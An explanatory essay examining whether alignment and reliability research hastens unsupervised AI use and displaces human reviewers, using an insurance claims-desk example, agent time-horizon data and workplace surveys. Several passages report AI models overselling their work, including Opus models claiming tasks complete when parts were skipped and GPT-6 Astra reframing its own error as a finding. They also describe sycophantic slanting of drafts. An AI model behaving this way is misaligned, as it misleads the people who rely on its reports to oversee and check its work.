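# When Reliability and Alignment Fixes Are What Automation Is Waiting For

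## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems try to do what their developers and users intend. Most alignment researchers want to prevent harm, from chatbots that flatter their users to, at worst, AI systems that escape human control. Their research may also let AI work without supervision sooner, and the people who supervise it would then lose that work. Companies that use AI still pay people to check much of what it produces, partly because it makes mistakes, and fixing those mistakes would remove one reason to pay them.

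### A claims desk

Suppose a storm cuts the power to a house in Adelaide for twenty hours and spoils 250 Australian dollars' worth of food. The owner files a claim online with Allianz, the German insurer. Since July 2025, Allianz has processed such claims in Australia with seven AI agents (an agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task with little human direction). Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* (2025) describes how the agents divide the work. One plans the work and another handles data security. Others check that the policy covers spoiled food, confirm that there was a storm, look for signs of fraud and calculate the amount. The last one summarizes the others' findings for a claims handler. All this takes less than five minutes. The handler then decides whether to pay, and Maria Janssen, an Allianz executive, says the company designed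 the system never to automate that decision.

The handler is a *human in the loop*, a person who must review or approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (2026) uses the phrase more loosely, to include staff who monitor a system and can step in, which may leave most outputs unread. At Allianz's German pet insurance business, software reads the vet's invoice, AI models compare it with the policy, and for simple claims the money arrives within hours. In 2025 the business processed 49.7 per cent of pet claims this way from start to finish, while people handled cases in which the system was uncertain. The fully automated claims are examples of *unsupervised use*, in which an AI system's output takes effect with no human review, even if somebody studies the statistics afterwards.

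So one insurer runs both arrangements at once, and the important question is what moves a task from one to the other. What then happens to the handler is a separate question. *Displacement* is the loss of paid work because an AI system now does it. Allianz presents its Australian system as a way to free handlers for complicated claims and distressed customers. If every handler moved to that work at the same pay and hours, there would be no displacement.

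In a simpler example, a single AI agent at an insurance claims desk reads each claim and drafts a decision to pay, pay in part or refuse, with reasons. A team of handlers reads every draft and approves or corrects it. The claims are large enough that a wrong refusal hurts a customer and a wrong payment costs the insurer a significant amount.

### What can be wrong with a draft

*Capability* is what an AI system can do at its best on a kind of task. If the agent can read a forty-page policy and apply the right exclusion clause, it has that capability, even if it sometimes gets the clause wrong. *Reliability* is how consistently and predictably a system does what it is capable of, and how bad its failures are. It includes how often the agent gets the clause wrong and what happens when it does.

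*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) takes the idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and the car industry and splits it into four parts, which apply easily to claims handling. An agent is consistent if the same claim, submitted twice, gets the same decision. It is robust if the decision stays the same when the claim is reworded or a database returns its columns in a new order. It is predictable if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80 per cent of the drafts it marks as 80 per cent certain should be right, and handlers can tell which ones to read closely. It is safe, in the paper's narrow sense, if its failures stay small, such as a payment that is a few dollars out rather than a deleted claims file.

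Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from capability. If an agent runs the same task many times and *p* is the share of runs that succeed, its consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails, so a weak agent can be more consistent than a far more capable one. They also keep safety out of their overall average, because a system that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent would still average well. Insurers have the same reason not to rely on an agent's average accuracy.

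*Alignment* is the degree to which a system tries to do what its developers and users intend. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) separates intent alignment, where the system tries to do what someone wants, from impact alignment, where it succeeds. An agent that does its best but misreads a clause fails only at impact alignment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) also defines alignment by what a system is disposed to do with its capabilities, and treats reliability as a separate property.

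Many researchers use "alignment" more broadly. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals that share the name: AI that carries out its tasks reliably, AI that does not worsen social ills, and AI that does not take over. Under the task ideal, any output short of the most competent one possible counts as misaligned. Every fix for a drafting error would then count as alignment research, and an important part of the argument would be true merely by definition. Under the narrower meaning, whether a fix counts as alignment research depends on why the agent made the error.

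Two faults look more like failures of trying. *Sycophancy* is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. For example, a handler adds a note that the claimant seems dodgy, and the next draft contains new grounds for refusal. According to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), Perez and colleagues brought the term into alignment research in 2022, for a bias that comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers people approve of. People sometimes approve of false answers, so the model can learn to give them. The concept is still vaguely defined. Lim and Lee changed their own term from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between the August and October 2024 versions of one paper.

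*Overselling* is reporting work as better or more complete than it is. For example, the agent checks four of six documents and writes a summary implying that it checked all six. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes seeing this in his own work, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded. On large tasks with loose instructions, the models tended to skip the trickier parts and then submit long lists of what they had done, sometimes with neat check marks. When he asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically answered at once that they had not. He saw the problem mostly on hard or unusual work and on *hard-to-check tasks*, whose results neither a program nor a quick expert review can judge well. He was also pushing the models close to their limits, and he expects that people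 who work closely with them on ordinary programming see less overselling. It may well be less common with routine claims too.

Even a little overselling is a problem for a claims desk, though, because the handler uses the agent's summary to decide how closely to read the file. An error flagged in the summary takes a minute to fix, while one the summary hides may take an hour to find. A handler who has been misled a few times will go back to reading everything.

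### Why cheaper AI would change nothing at the desk

Suppose the price of running the agent falls by half. The insurer's computing bill shrinks, but handlers still have to read every draft, so the insurer needs as many of them as before. If the agent instead becomes ten times faster, drafts pile up sooner in front of the same people. Now suppose price and speed stay the same, but errors become so rare and so mild that the insurer is willing to send drafts out unread. (How rare they must be depends on what a mistake costs compared with a handler's time.) The insurer then no longer needs handlers to read every draft. Errors were the *binding constraint*, the one limit whose loosening would change the outcome while the others stay as they are.

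The same test can also show that errors are not what is holding up automation. If a law or company rule requires a person to sign every decision, the handler is still needed even if the drafts are flawless. Allianz's rule that a person decides on each Australian payout seems to be an example. But companies often write such rules because of errors, and may relax them once the errors are gone. An outsider today would struggle to tell whether a particular rule would remain without the errors.

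The argument makes the simplifying assumption that a company waits until reliability reaches a fixed level and then releases the system. Under that assumption, better reliability only makes the release earlier, and the system is no more reliable when released than it would have been without the improvement. A company that trades reliability against speed and price would instead use part of each improvement to make better decisions and only part to release earlier.

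### The argument in five steps

With these terms the argument is short.

1. Faults of reliability and judgment keep people in the loop. The handlers read every draft because some drafts are wrong, slanted to please or oversold, and because the agent sometimes chooses badly where the policy leaves room for choice.
2. Alignment research cures those faults.
3. It cures them sooner than companies and other researchers would have done without it.
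4. Unsupervised use and displacement follow. The insurer stops the reviews, and then stops paying for the reviewers.
5. The harm is large enough to weigh against the benefits of the research.

The argument starts from a familiar complaint, that AI is unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues cite a global Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, who named unreliability, including the labour of verifying AI's output, more often than any other concern. People's dislike of checking does not establish that employers would stop paying for it if they could. Any one of the five claims could be false while the other four are true.

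The desk offers an example of each. The insurer might keep people in the job because it wants someone who can answer to the regulator or to an angry customer, not because the agent makes errors. The errors that matter might be failures of ability, which a larger model or a better document scanner would fix without any alignment research. Or alignment research might fix them, but only a month before the agent's vendor would have done so to keep the insurer's business. The *counterfactual speed-up*, meaning how much sooner something happens because of a piece of work, given what others would have done anyway, would then be one month. The insurer might drop the reviews but keep the staff, moving them to flood claims that have waited for weeks. Or all the expected displacement might happen and still matter little compared with customers getting their money the same day, or with whatever larger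 dangers the research averts.

The claim that alignment research fixes the faults is somewhat in tension with the claim that it fixes them early. Both depend on *entanglement*, the extent to which the same work improves both safety and capability or commercial usefulness. Work that makes an agent much more useful to an insurer has a strong effect on the desk, but it is also the work that vendors have the most reason to fund themselves.

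The conclusion needs all five claims, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gave each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give all five together about a 33 per cent chance. This calculation is crude because it treats each claim as either true or false, when most can hold in part. For example, research may bring a few cures slightly sooner and reduce some handlers' hours. Better data could in principle settle the first four claims, but the fifth is a judgement about how much a lost job counts against an averted harm, and people who agree on every fact may still disagree about that.

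### Where the idea came from

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described much of the mechanism in a 2020 survey of research areas, though he had a different harm in mind. He wrote that progress in alignment "hastens the pace" at which developers put powerful AI systems into use, and he feared this would leave society less time to agree on treaties to govern them. He also wrote that technology companies have every incentive to work on robustness to changing conditions themselves, because they cannot roll out products without it. He rated both that area and research on learning human preferences 1 out of 10 for helpfulness in preventing human extinction or anything comparably bad.

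The phrase "binding constraint" comes from an essay that welcomed the prospect of alignment holding back deployment, *Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment.* (Aschenbrenner, 2023). It addressed people who wanted their company or country to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, thought these readers were forgetting how society would react. In February 2020 hardly anyone around him seemed to be paying attention to covid, and a few weeks later the United States was in lockdown. He expected a similar shift as AGI approached, probably a clumsy one, with the press, employees, company boards and the national security establishment all putting pressure on developers. He thought they would not let a company deploy a system that many experts gave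 a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, just as the US drug regulator would not approve a medicine with that level of risk.

Aschenbrenner argued that developers could not offer the needed assurance with the methods of the time, because those methods relied on human supervision, and nobody can supervise a model that proposes 100,000 lines of code too complicated for people to understand. A developer whose safety case remained ambiguous would therefore be unable to release its system, and one with a solution clear enough to command consensus would win. He said only that alignment "could well be" the binding constraint, but his argument needed only moderate odds. If the obstacle arose in half of all possible futures, he noted, alignment would be enormously valuable commercially, perhaps so valuable that companies would start treating their techniques as trade secrets.

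Most of the essay concerns superhuman systems and public alarm, not cases like an insurer weighing the cost of wrong refusals, but one passage comes closer. Aschenbrenner argued that people need not fear extinction to see why alignment matters, since no company could deploy a hypothetical GPT-7 "all across the economy" without reliable assurance that it would not break the law. The obstacle here is ordinary misconduct at work, and removing it would open every industry to such systems. He counted that as a reason to put far more effort into alignment. A reader who worries about what such use would do to wages can accept his whole account of how alignment enables deployment and take it as a warning.

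The economics writer Noah Smith looks at the same mechanism from the worker's side. On his blog, Noahpinion, he predicts that demand for human labour to keep AI aligned will grow, and offers this as one answer to what people will do for a living. If he is right, those jobs are the most exposed to progress in alignment research.

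## Why does an error rate keep a person in the job?

Before the claims agent can draft a decision, it has to complete steps such as finding the right policy, reading the exclusions, matching the dates, looking up the weather record and adding up the receipts. Suppose a claim takes 20 such steps, the agent gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the draft. The chance of a sound draft is then 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. At 99.9 per cent a step, it is 98 per cent. An improvement of less than two percentage points on each step would therefore cut the share of bad drafts reaching the handlers from about one in three to one in fifty.

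The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never catches its own. If the 98 per cent agent caught and fixed half of its errors along the way, it would get 82 per cent of drafts right, the same as if it made half as many errors.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each agent about six attempts at every task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon as the length at which the curve predicts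 success four times in five. Both horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. The agent usually finishes several times faster.

In METR's first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizons, and both doubled about every seven months. Growth has since sped up, and the measurements have become less reliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at about 4.9 hours for 50 per cent success. The estimate for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, is about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's task suite had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on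 that suite.

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues with longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

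*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take a human rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder after that. An agent that progresses from 3-minute to 30-minute claims has therefore improved much less than one that progresses from 30-minute to five-hour claims.

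METR's tasks are also tidier than office work, because METR picks self-contained ones that a program can mark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating METR's curve to the best models of September 2026 gives an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the horizon for Google's, which implies horizons of roughly 12 and 9 minutes.

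### The half-life model

An insurer cares about success rates far above 80 per cent, but METR publishes no 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A model of how agents fail can be used to estimate it instead, though this carries some risk.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent might have the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Success then decays the way a radioactive isotope does. If *T* is the length of task the agent completes half the time, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

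2^(−*t*/*T*)

Doubling a task's length squares an agent's success rate. The longest task an agent can do with success rate *p* is *T* × log₂(1/*p*), where *T* is the length of task it completes half the time. An agent with a *T* of 10 hours has an 80 per cent success rate on tasks of about 3.2 hours, and a 99 per cent success rate on tasks of about 9 minutes. The 50 per cent length is 69 times the 99 per cent length, a gap of about six doublings. If horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace, as METR expects, an agent would need 22 months at the recent rate to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 99 times in 100, or about three and a half years at the older rate.

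Ord called the evidence for a constant failure rate only suggestive, and METR's figures already fitted it imperfectly. A constant rate makes the 80 per cent horizon about three times shorter than the 50 per cent one, but METR had found it four to six times shorter. Later analysts tried a more flexible curve, exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ), where *s* sets the scale. The failure rate is constant when κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on when κ is below 1. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that one such analysis put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and that Ord replaced the constant rate with a falling one in 2026.

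A falling failure rate sounds like good news for automation. For a given *T*, though, it means that more of the failures come early, so very high reliability runs out even sooner. These are the longest tasks that an agent with a *T* of 10 hours could do at each success rate:

| Success rate | Constant failure rate (κ = 1) | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
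| 80% | 3.2 hours | 2.8 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 1.2 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 5 minutes | 31 seconds |

However, the curve may be misleading about how the failure rate changes within a task. Suppose the agent never fails on half of all claims, and on the other half has a constant failure rate with a half-life of one hour. Overall, a quarter of runs fail in the first hour, a sixth of the survivors in the second and a tenth of the survivors in the third. The overall failure rate falls because the hard claims drop out early, even though the rate on each claim is constant. Zhao proves that a curve of the kind METR fits, when it is as shallow as METR's usually are, is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays level or rises within each task. One analysis that used repeated runs to correct for differences between tasks found a rising rate.

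Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard wherever it occurs, by giving chains of simple sums to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. A second small model showed a larger gap on longer chains. Much of the effect seems to come from the longer input. If larger agents behave similarly, a vendor who measures the error rate per step on short claims and compounds it over long ones will underestimate how often the long ones go wrong.

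Exponential decay is still a decent first approximation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) used 10,664 runs to compare three shapes of decline across 36 combinations of model and task, and a constant rate of loss per step fitted best in 28. In the other eight, success dropped sharply, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to some critical length. A sharp drop would suit an insurer well, because the insurer could release every claim shorter than the critical length and send the rest to a handler.

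### When checking stops paying

How low the error rate must be before the insurer can save money by dropping human review depends on what a review costs and what an uncaught error costs. Suppose a handler's review costs $10 a case and catches every error, while an uncaught error costs the insurer $200 in complaints, corrections and wrong payments. If a share *e* of drafts contain an error, sending them out unread costs an average of $200 × *e* a case. That is cheaper than review when *e* is below 5 per cent.

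When the agent's error rate drops from 20 per cent to 6 per cent, no handler loses any work, because unread drafts would still cost the insurer $12 each, more than the $10 it pays for a review. When the rate drops from 6 per cent to 4 per cent, unread drafts cost $8 each and the insurer stops all the reviews. This smaller improvement saves the insurer only $2 a case but eliminates $10 of paid work. Customers may also do worse, because four claims in a hundred now go out wrong, whereas the handlers used to catch every mistake.

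Real claims desks would change less abruptly, because errors cost more on some claims than on others. If an error costs $10,000, a $10 review is worth paying for until the error rate falls below 0.1 per cent, so the insurer would stop reviewing small claims long before large ones. The threshold also depends on how many errors handlers catch and what a review costs. If an error costs $200 and handlers catch only half the errors, a $10 review is worth paying for only while the error rate is above 10 per cent. If they catch every error and better software halves the time a review takes, and so its cost, reviewing stays worthwhile down to 2.5 per cent.

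When the agent oversells its work with summaries that hide errors, reviews take longer and catch fewer errors, so the insurer would stop reviewing at a higher error rate. Fixing only the overselling would therefore make handlers more worth employing, unless the insurer could also tell from the agent's honest reports which drafts it could safely leave unread.

### Flagging the doubtful cases

Suppose the agent still makes errors in 10 per cent of drafts, but now flags a fifth of all drafts as doubtful, and these contain 90 per cent of the errors. Out of 100 cases, handlers read the 20 flagged drafts, at a cost of $200, and catch nine errors. They miss the tenth, which is among the 80 unread drafts and costs another $200. The total is $400, or $4 a case, compared with $10 for reviewing everything and $20 for reviewing nothing. Handlers do four fifths less reviewing even though the agent is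 no more accurate than before.

The 5 per cent rule applies separately to the flagged drafts, which have an error rate of 45 per cent, and the rest, which have an error rate of 1.25 per cent. Without flags, the insurer would need an agent with an error rate of 2 per cent to bring its costs down to $4 a case, so useful flags are worth as much to it as removing four fifths of the errors. If the agent flagged a fifth of the drafts at random, the cost would be $18 a case. Flagging costs less than reading everything only if the flagged fifth contains more than 60 per cent of the errors.

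Rabanser and colleagues separately measure two properties of an agent's stated confidence that matter here. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates successes from failures. They measure discrimination by taking every pair of one success and one failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence.

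An agent can have either calibration or discrimination without the other. If it marks every draft 90 per cent certain and is right 90 per cent of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for sorting. An agent that gives its good drafts 99 per cent and its bad ones 95 is wildly overconfident but sorts perfectly, and the insurer could find the right cut-off from a few months of records. The insurer needs discrimination to drop reviews. Calibration lets it set the cut-off without those records, by reading any draft whose stated chance of being right is below 95 per cent.

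Sorting is possible only if errors cluster in recognisable cases, and METR's data suggest that many do. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a middling average can include many tasks that need no checking, if anyone can tell in advance which they are. Running the agent twice and comparing the answers will not always help, because the agent may misread a clause the same way both times.

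### The weakest link

Economists have a standard model for work in which one bad step spoils the rest. Michael Kremer published it in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The value of the output depends on the quality of every step multiplied together, as in the 20-step claim. If one step of a two-step job improves from 90 to 100 per cent reliability, the whole job improves by 5 percentage points when the other step works half the time, and by 10 when it always works. Each fix is worth more once the others are done, so the last one is worth the most.

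The review threshold makes the last repair matter even more. Suppose 13 per cent of drafts are bad: 6 per cent because the agent misread a clause, 4 per cent because it slanted the draft to please the handler, and 3 per cent because it oversold its work. The vendor fixes the misreading, errors fall to 7 per cent, and every handler stays. A later fix for the slanting cuts errors to 3 per cent, below the threshold, and the reviews end. If the repairs had come in the opposite order, the reading fix would have ended them. The same piece of alignment research can therefore end a whole desk's reviewing work if it arrives last, but none of it if it arrives first. Crediting or blaming the research for the full effect would be misleading in either case.

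The same multiplication can also raise the value of human work. David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), argues that when automation makes some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the steps people still do become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands some tasks to a machine has more time for the others and does them better. They find that labour income can rise under partial automation. They also find that the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up risk task by task, overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. Firms may have to automate several tasks at once, they find, so adoption can jump even when the machines improve smoothly.

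In an invented example, a handler divides the day between reading files and talking to customers. The quality of each task equals the share of the day it gets, and output is the product of the two, so an even split produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine takes over the reading with a quality of 0.6, the handler can spend all day with customers, and output rises to 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If the machine cannot talk to customers at all, nothing gets produced without the handler, whose contribution has risen from 0.25 to 0.6. But if the machine can also talk to customers with a quality of 0.6, it produces 0.36 alone, and the handler adds only 0.24. At 0.9 on both tasks, the handler adds 0.09. The handler's remaining task therefore gains value as machines improve at the other tasks, but loses value once they improve at that task too.

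People may also lose tasks that they do better than the machine. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which firms can have AI do several neighbouring steps without a person in between, as a "chain". If a step falls in the middle of a chain, a firm may give it to the AI even though people do it better. For example, if the agent checks the cover and calculates the payment, stopping in between for a handler to judge the cause of the damage may cost more than the handler's better judgement saves. In the paper's data, AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones.

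Reviewers are more exposed than most workers to improvements in the agent. A better agent can make talking to customers more valuable, because that complements its work, but it makes checking less valuable, because checking substitutes for accuracy. A review is worth the loss it can be expected to prevent. At the claims desk, that is $40 when a fifth of drafts are wrong, $12 at 6 per cent and $8 at 4 per cent. Each review takes $10 of the handler's time, so at 4 per cent it costs more than it is worth.

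## Is unreliability what holds automation back today?

The imaginary insurer keeps its handlers because too many of the agent's drafts are wrong. It is hard to tell whether real companies keep people for the same reason, because nobody can give a company an agent that never errs and see whether it still keeps its reviewers. Researchers have instead asked companies or measured how agents behave. A few organisations also come close to this experiment, because little besides the quality of the AI's work prevents them from automating.

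### What teams with working agents report

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied agents that companies already use. They interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Fourteen had an agent in full production, and six were running a final pilot. Each interview lasted 30 to 90 minutes, and at least three researchers coded the notes independently. Another 306 practitioners answered an online survey, and the main results come from the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot.

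These companies limit how much their agents do on their own. In the survey, 68 per cent said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47 per cent said fewer than five. People evaluate the agent's work at 74 per cent of the companies, and a second AI model does so at 52 per cent, often alongside people. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fix the order of the work in advance. One team's agent, which prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment, always looks up the coverage, then reviews the medical need, then looks for risks. That team also has a model score its confidence in each answer. It sends experts the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest, much like the flagging scheme at the claims desk.

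Speed and price matter much less to these teams. Two thirds of respondents can wait minutes or longer for an answer, and only 15 per cent call delay a critical obstacle. The interviewed teams said running the agent costs almost nothing compared with paying the experts whose time it saves.

Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main challenge in development, but their survey evidence for this is weak. Of the 29 people who ranked five groups of challenges, eleven (38 per cent) put "core technical performance" first, five (17 per cent) chose compliance and user trust, and one (3 per cent) chose transparency and governance. Core technical performance includes reliability, but also response times, growth in users and shortages of computing power. The 74 per cent figure comes from 31 answers and includes checks made during development, so it does not mean that three quarters of companies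 review every output. The figure for steps comes from 60 answers, and some of the "interventions" may just be users typing their next request.

The interviews are better evidence. Seven of the 20 teams rely on expert review while they build tests for their own tasks from scratch. Five described errors that multiplied as tasks became more complex, so they often added a human check.

Pan and colleagues found their interviewees through professional networks and at events about agents, mostly in the Americas, and they ask readers not to treat the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The main sample covers only deployed systems, so it leaves out companies where lawyers, old databases or managers stopped the project. Most respondents were also engineers, who tend to notice engineering problems. The study is good evidence that errors keep people involved where agents already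 work, but it offers little evidence about what keeps agents out of other companies.

### Two years of reliability measurements

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents directly instead of asking companies about them. They ran 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

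The researchers tested each of their four parts of reliability separately. For consistency, they ran every agent on every task five times under identical conditions. For robustness, they reworded each task five ways, made tools fail 20 per cent of the time, and changed details such as date formats. They measured predictability by asking the agent, after it had finished, how confident it was on a scale from 0 to 100. For safety, they used another model to check the transcripts for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a skipped identity check.

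Over 24 months accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability rose only a little. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and almost absent on GAIA. The parts also moved at different speeds:

| Part of reliability | What changed between early 2024 and mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Little improvement. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. |
| Robustness | Most agents already coped with failing tools and new formats. Rewording a request still threw many of them off. |
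| Predictability | Calibration improved clearly. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks, but stagnated or worsened on GAIA. |
| Safety | The newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. |

The study's online dashboard, Princeton's *Agent*, gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 79.5 per cent and a consistency of 0.84 on one benchmark, but 62.8 per cent and 0.61 on the other. The model's robustness is at least 0.95 on both.

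These measures are separate from accuracy, so an agent's error rate can drop from 50 per cent to 20 per cent while its consistency stays the same. The results therefore don't show that errors have barely fallen. An insurer cares about both error rate and consistency, and probably more about error rate.

The result for discrimination, an agent's ability to tell its failures from its successes, matters more for claims handling, because dependable flags can replace most of the reviewing. Newer agents have become better at flagging their own failures on structured service work, which resembles claims handling, but not on open-ended research. That contrast rests on only two benchmarks, though, and the study ran each with only one set of supporting software.

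Rabanser and colleagues also point out that the same agent can be good enough in one role and useless in another. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a fine assistant for someone who reads everything it produces, but a company could not let it deal with customers unsupervised. They think this is why coding assistants spread so widely despite their errors.

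### Scores on real work in late 2026

Newer models have since made large gains on tests that resemble paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, when the best agent managed 2.5 per cent. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, grades changes to software on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. AutomationBench tests business workflows. The scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*:

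| Model | Remote Labor Index | FrontierCode 2.0 | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 49.1% | 51.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 32.4% | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 45.5% | 42.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 42.8% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 41.1% | 53.9% |

A client who hired Fable 5.2 for these freelance projects would still have to reject more than half of the results. But its score of 41 per cent doesn't show whether the problem is capability or reliability. An agent could get that score by always succeeding on 41 per cent of the projects and always failing on the rest, or by having a 41 per cent chance of success on each. In the first case, the client needs a more capable agent. In the second, the agent is already capable of doing every project, and the client could get far more usable work by running it several times on each, if the good attempts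 were easy to identify.

OpenAI's research department is a useful test case because it lacks most of the other obstacles to automation. The company builds the agents, controls the data and the computers, has no outside customers to reassure about its experiments, and openly aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Yet its agents still need a lot of help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied with the kind of task, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

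OpenAI has chosen to keep some decisions with people. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) noted that people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Even if an agent could finish every task unaided, people would still make those decisions, at least until the company changed its mind.

The research group Epoch AI ran a similar trial on itself, using tasks its staff do regularly. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the output by the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the result on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key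 finding about the models under test. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest leading models, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none reached the standard.

Epoch has partly automated one task, chart-making. It also dropped the task from the test, because Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt most of the time. This is a low bar for reliability, presumably because anyone can see at a glance that a chart is bad. As the argument predicts, a small organisation with no legal or technical barriers began automating the task soon after the quality was good enough.

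### Are companies letting go?

In August 2026 the technology site VentureBeat asked companies whether they let agents change live software systems based on automated tests alone, with no human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, 32 per cent already allow this for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24 per cent are building towards it within a year. Together these groups made up 56 per cent of respondents, down from 75 per cent in July. The share who expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

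A fall this large in a single month deserves suspicion. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of whom worked at organisations with autonomous agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, and this sample was self-selected from VentureBeat's readers and panel members, with different people answering each month. In August 53 per cent of respondents had the final say on buying AI, compared with 44 per cent in July. That difference alone does not explain the drop, because the share also fell among those decision-makers, from 88 to 61 per cent. But reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools almost doubled in the same month, from 31 to 59 per cent. Large companies rarely adopt anything that fast, which suggests that the two groups differed in ways the survey did not record.

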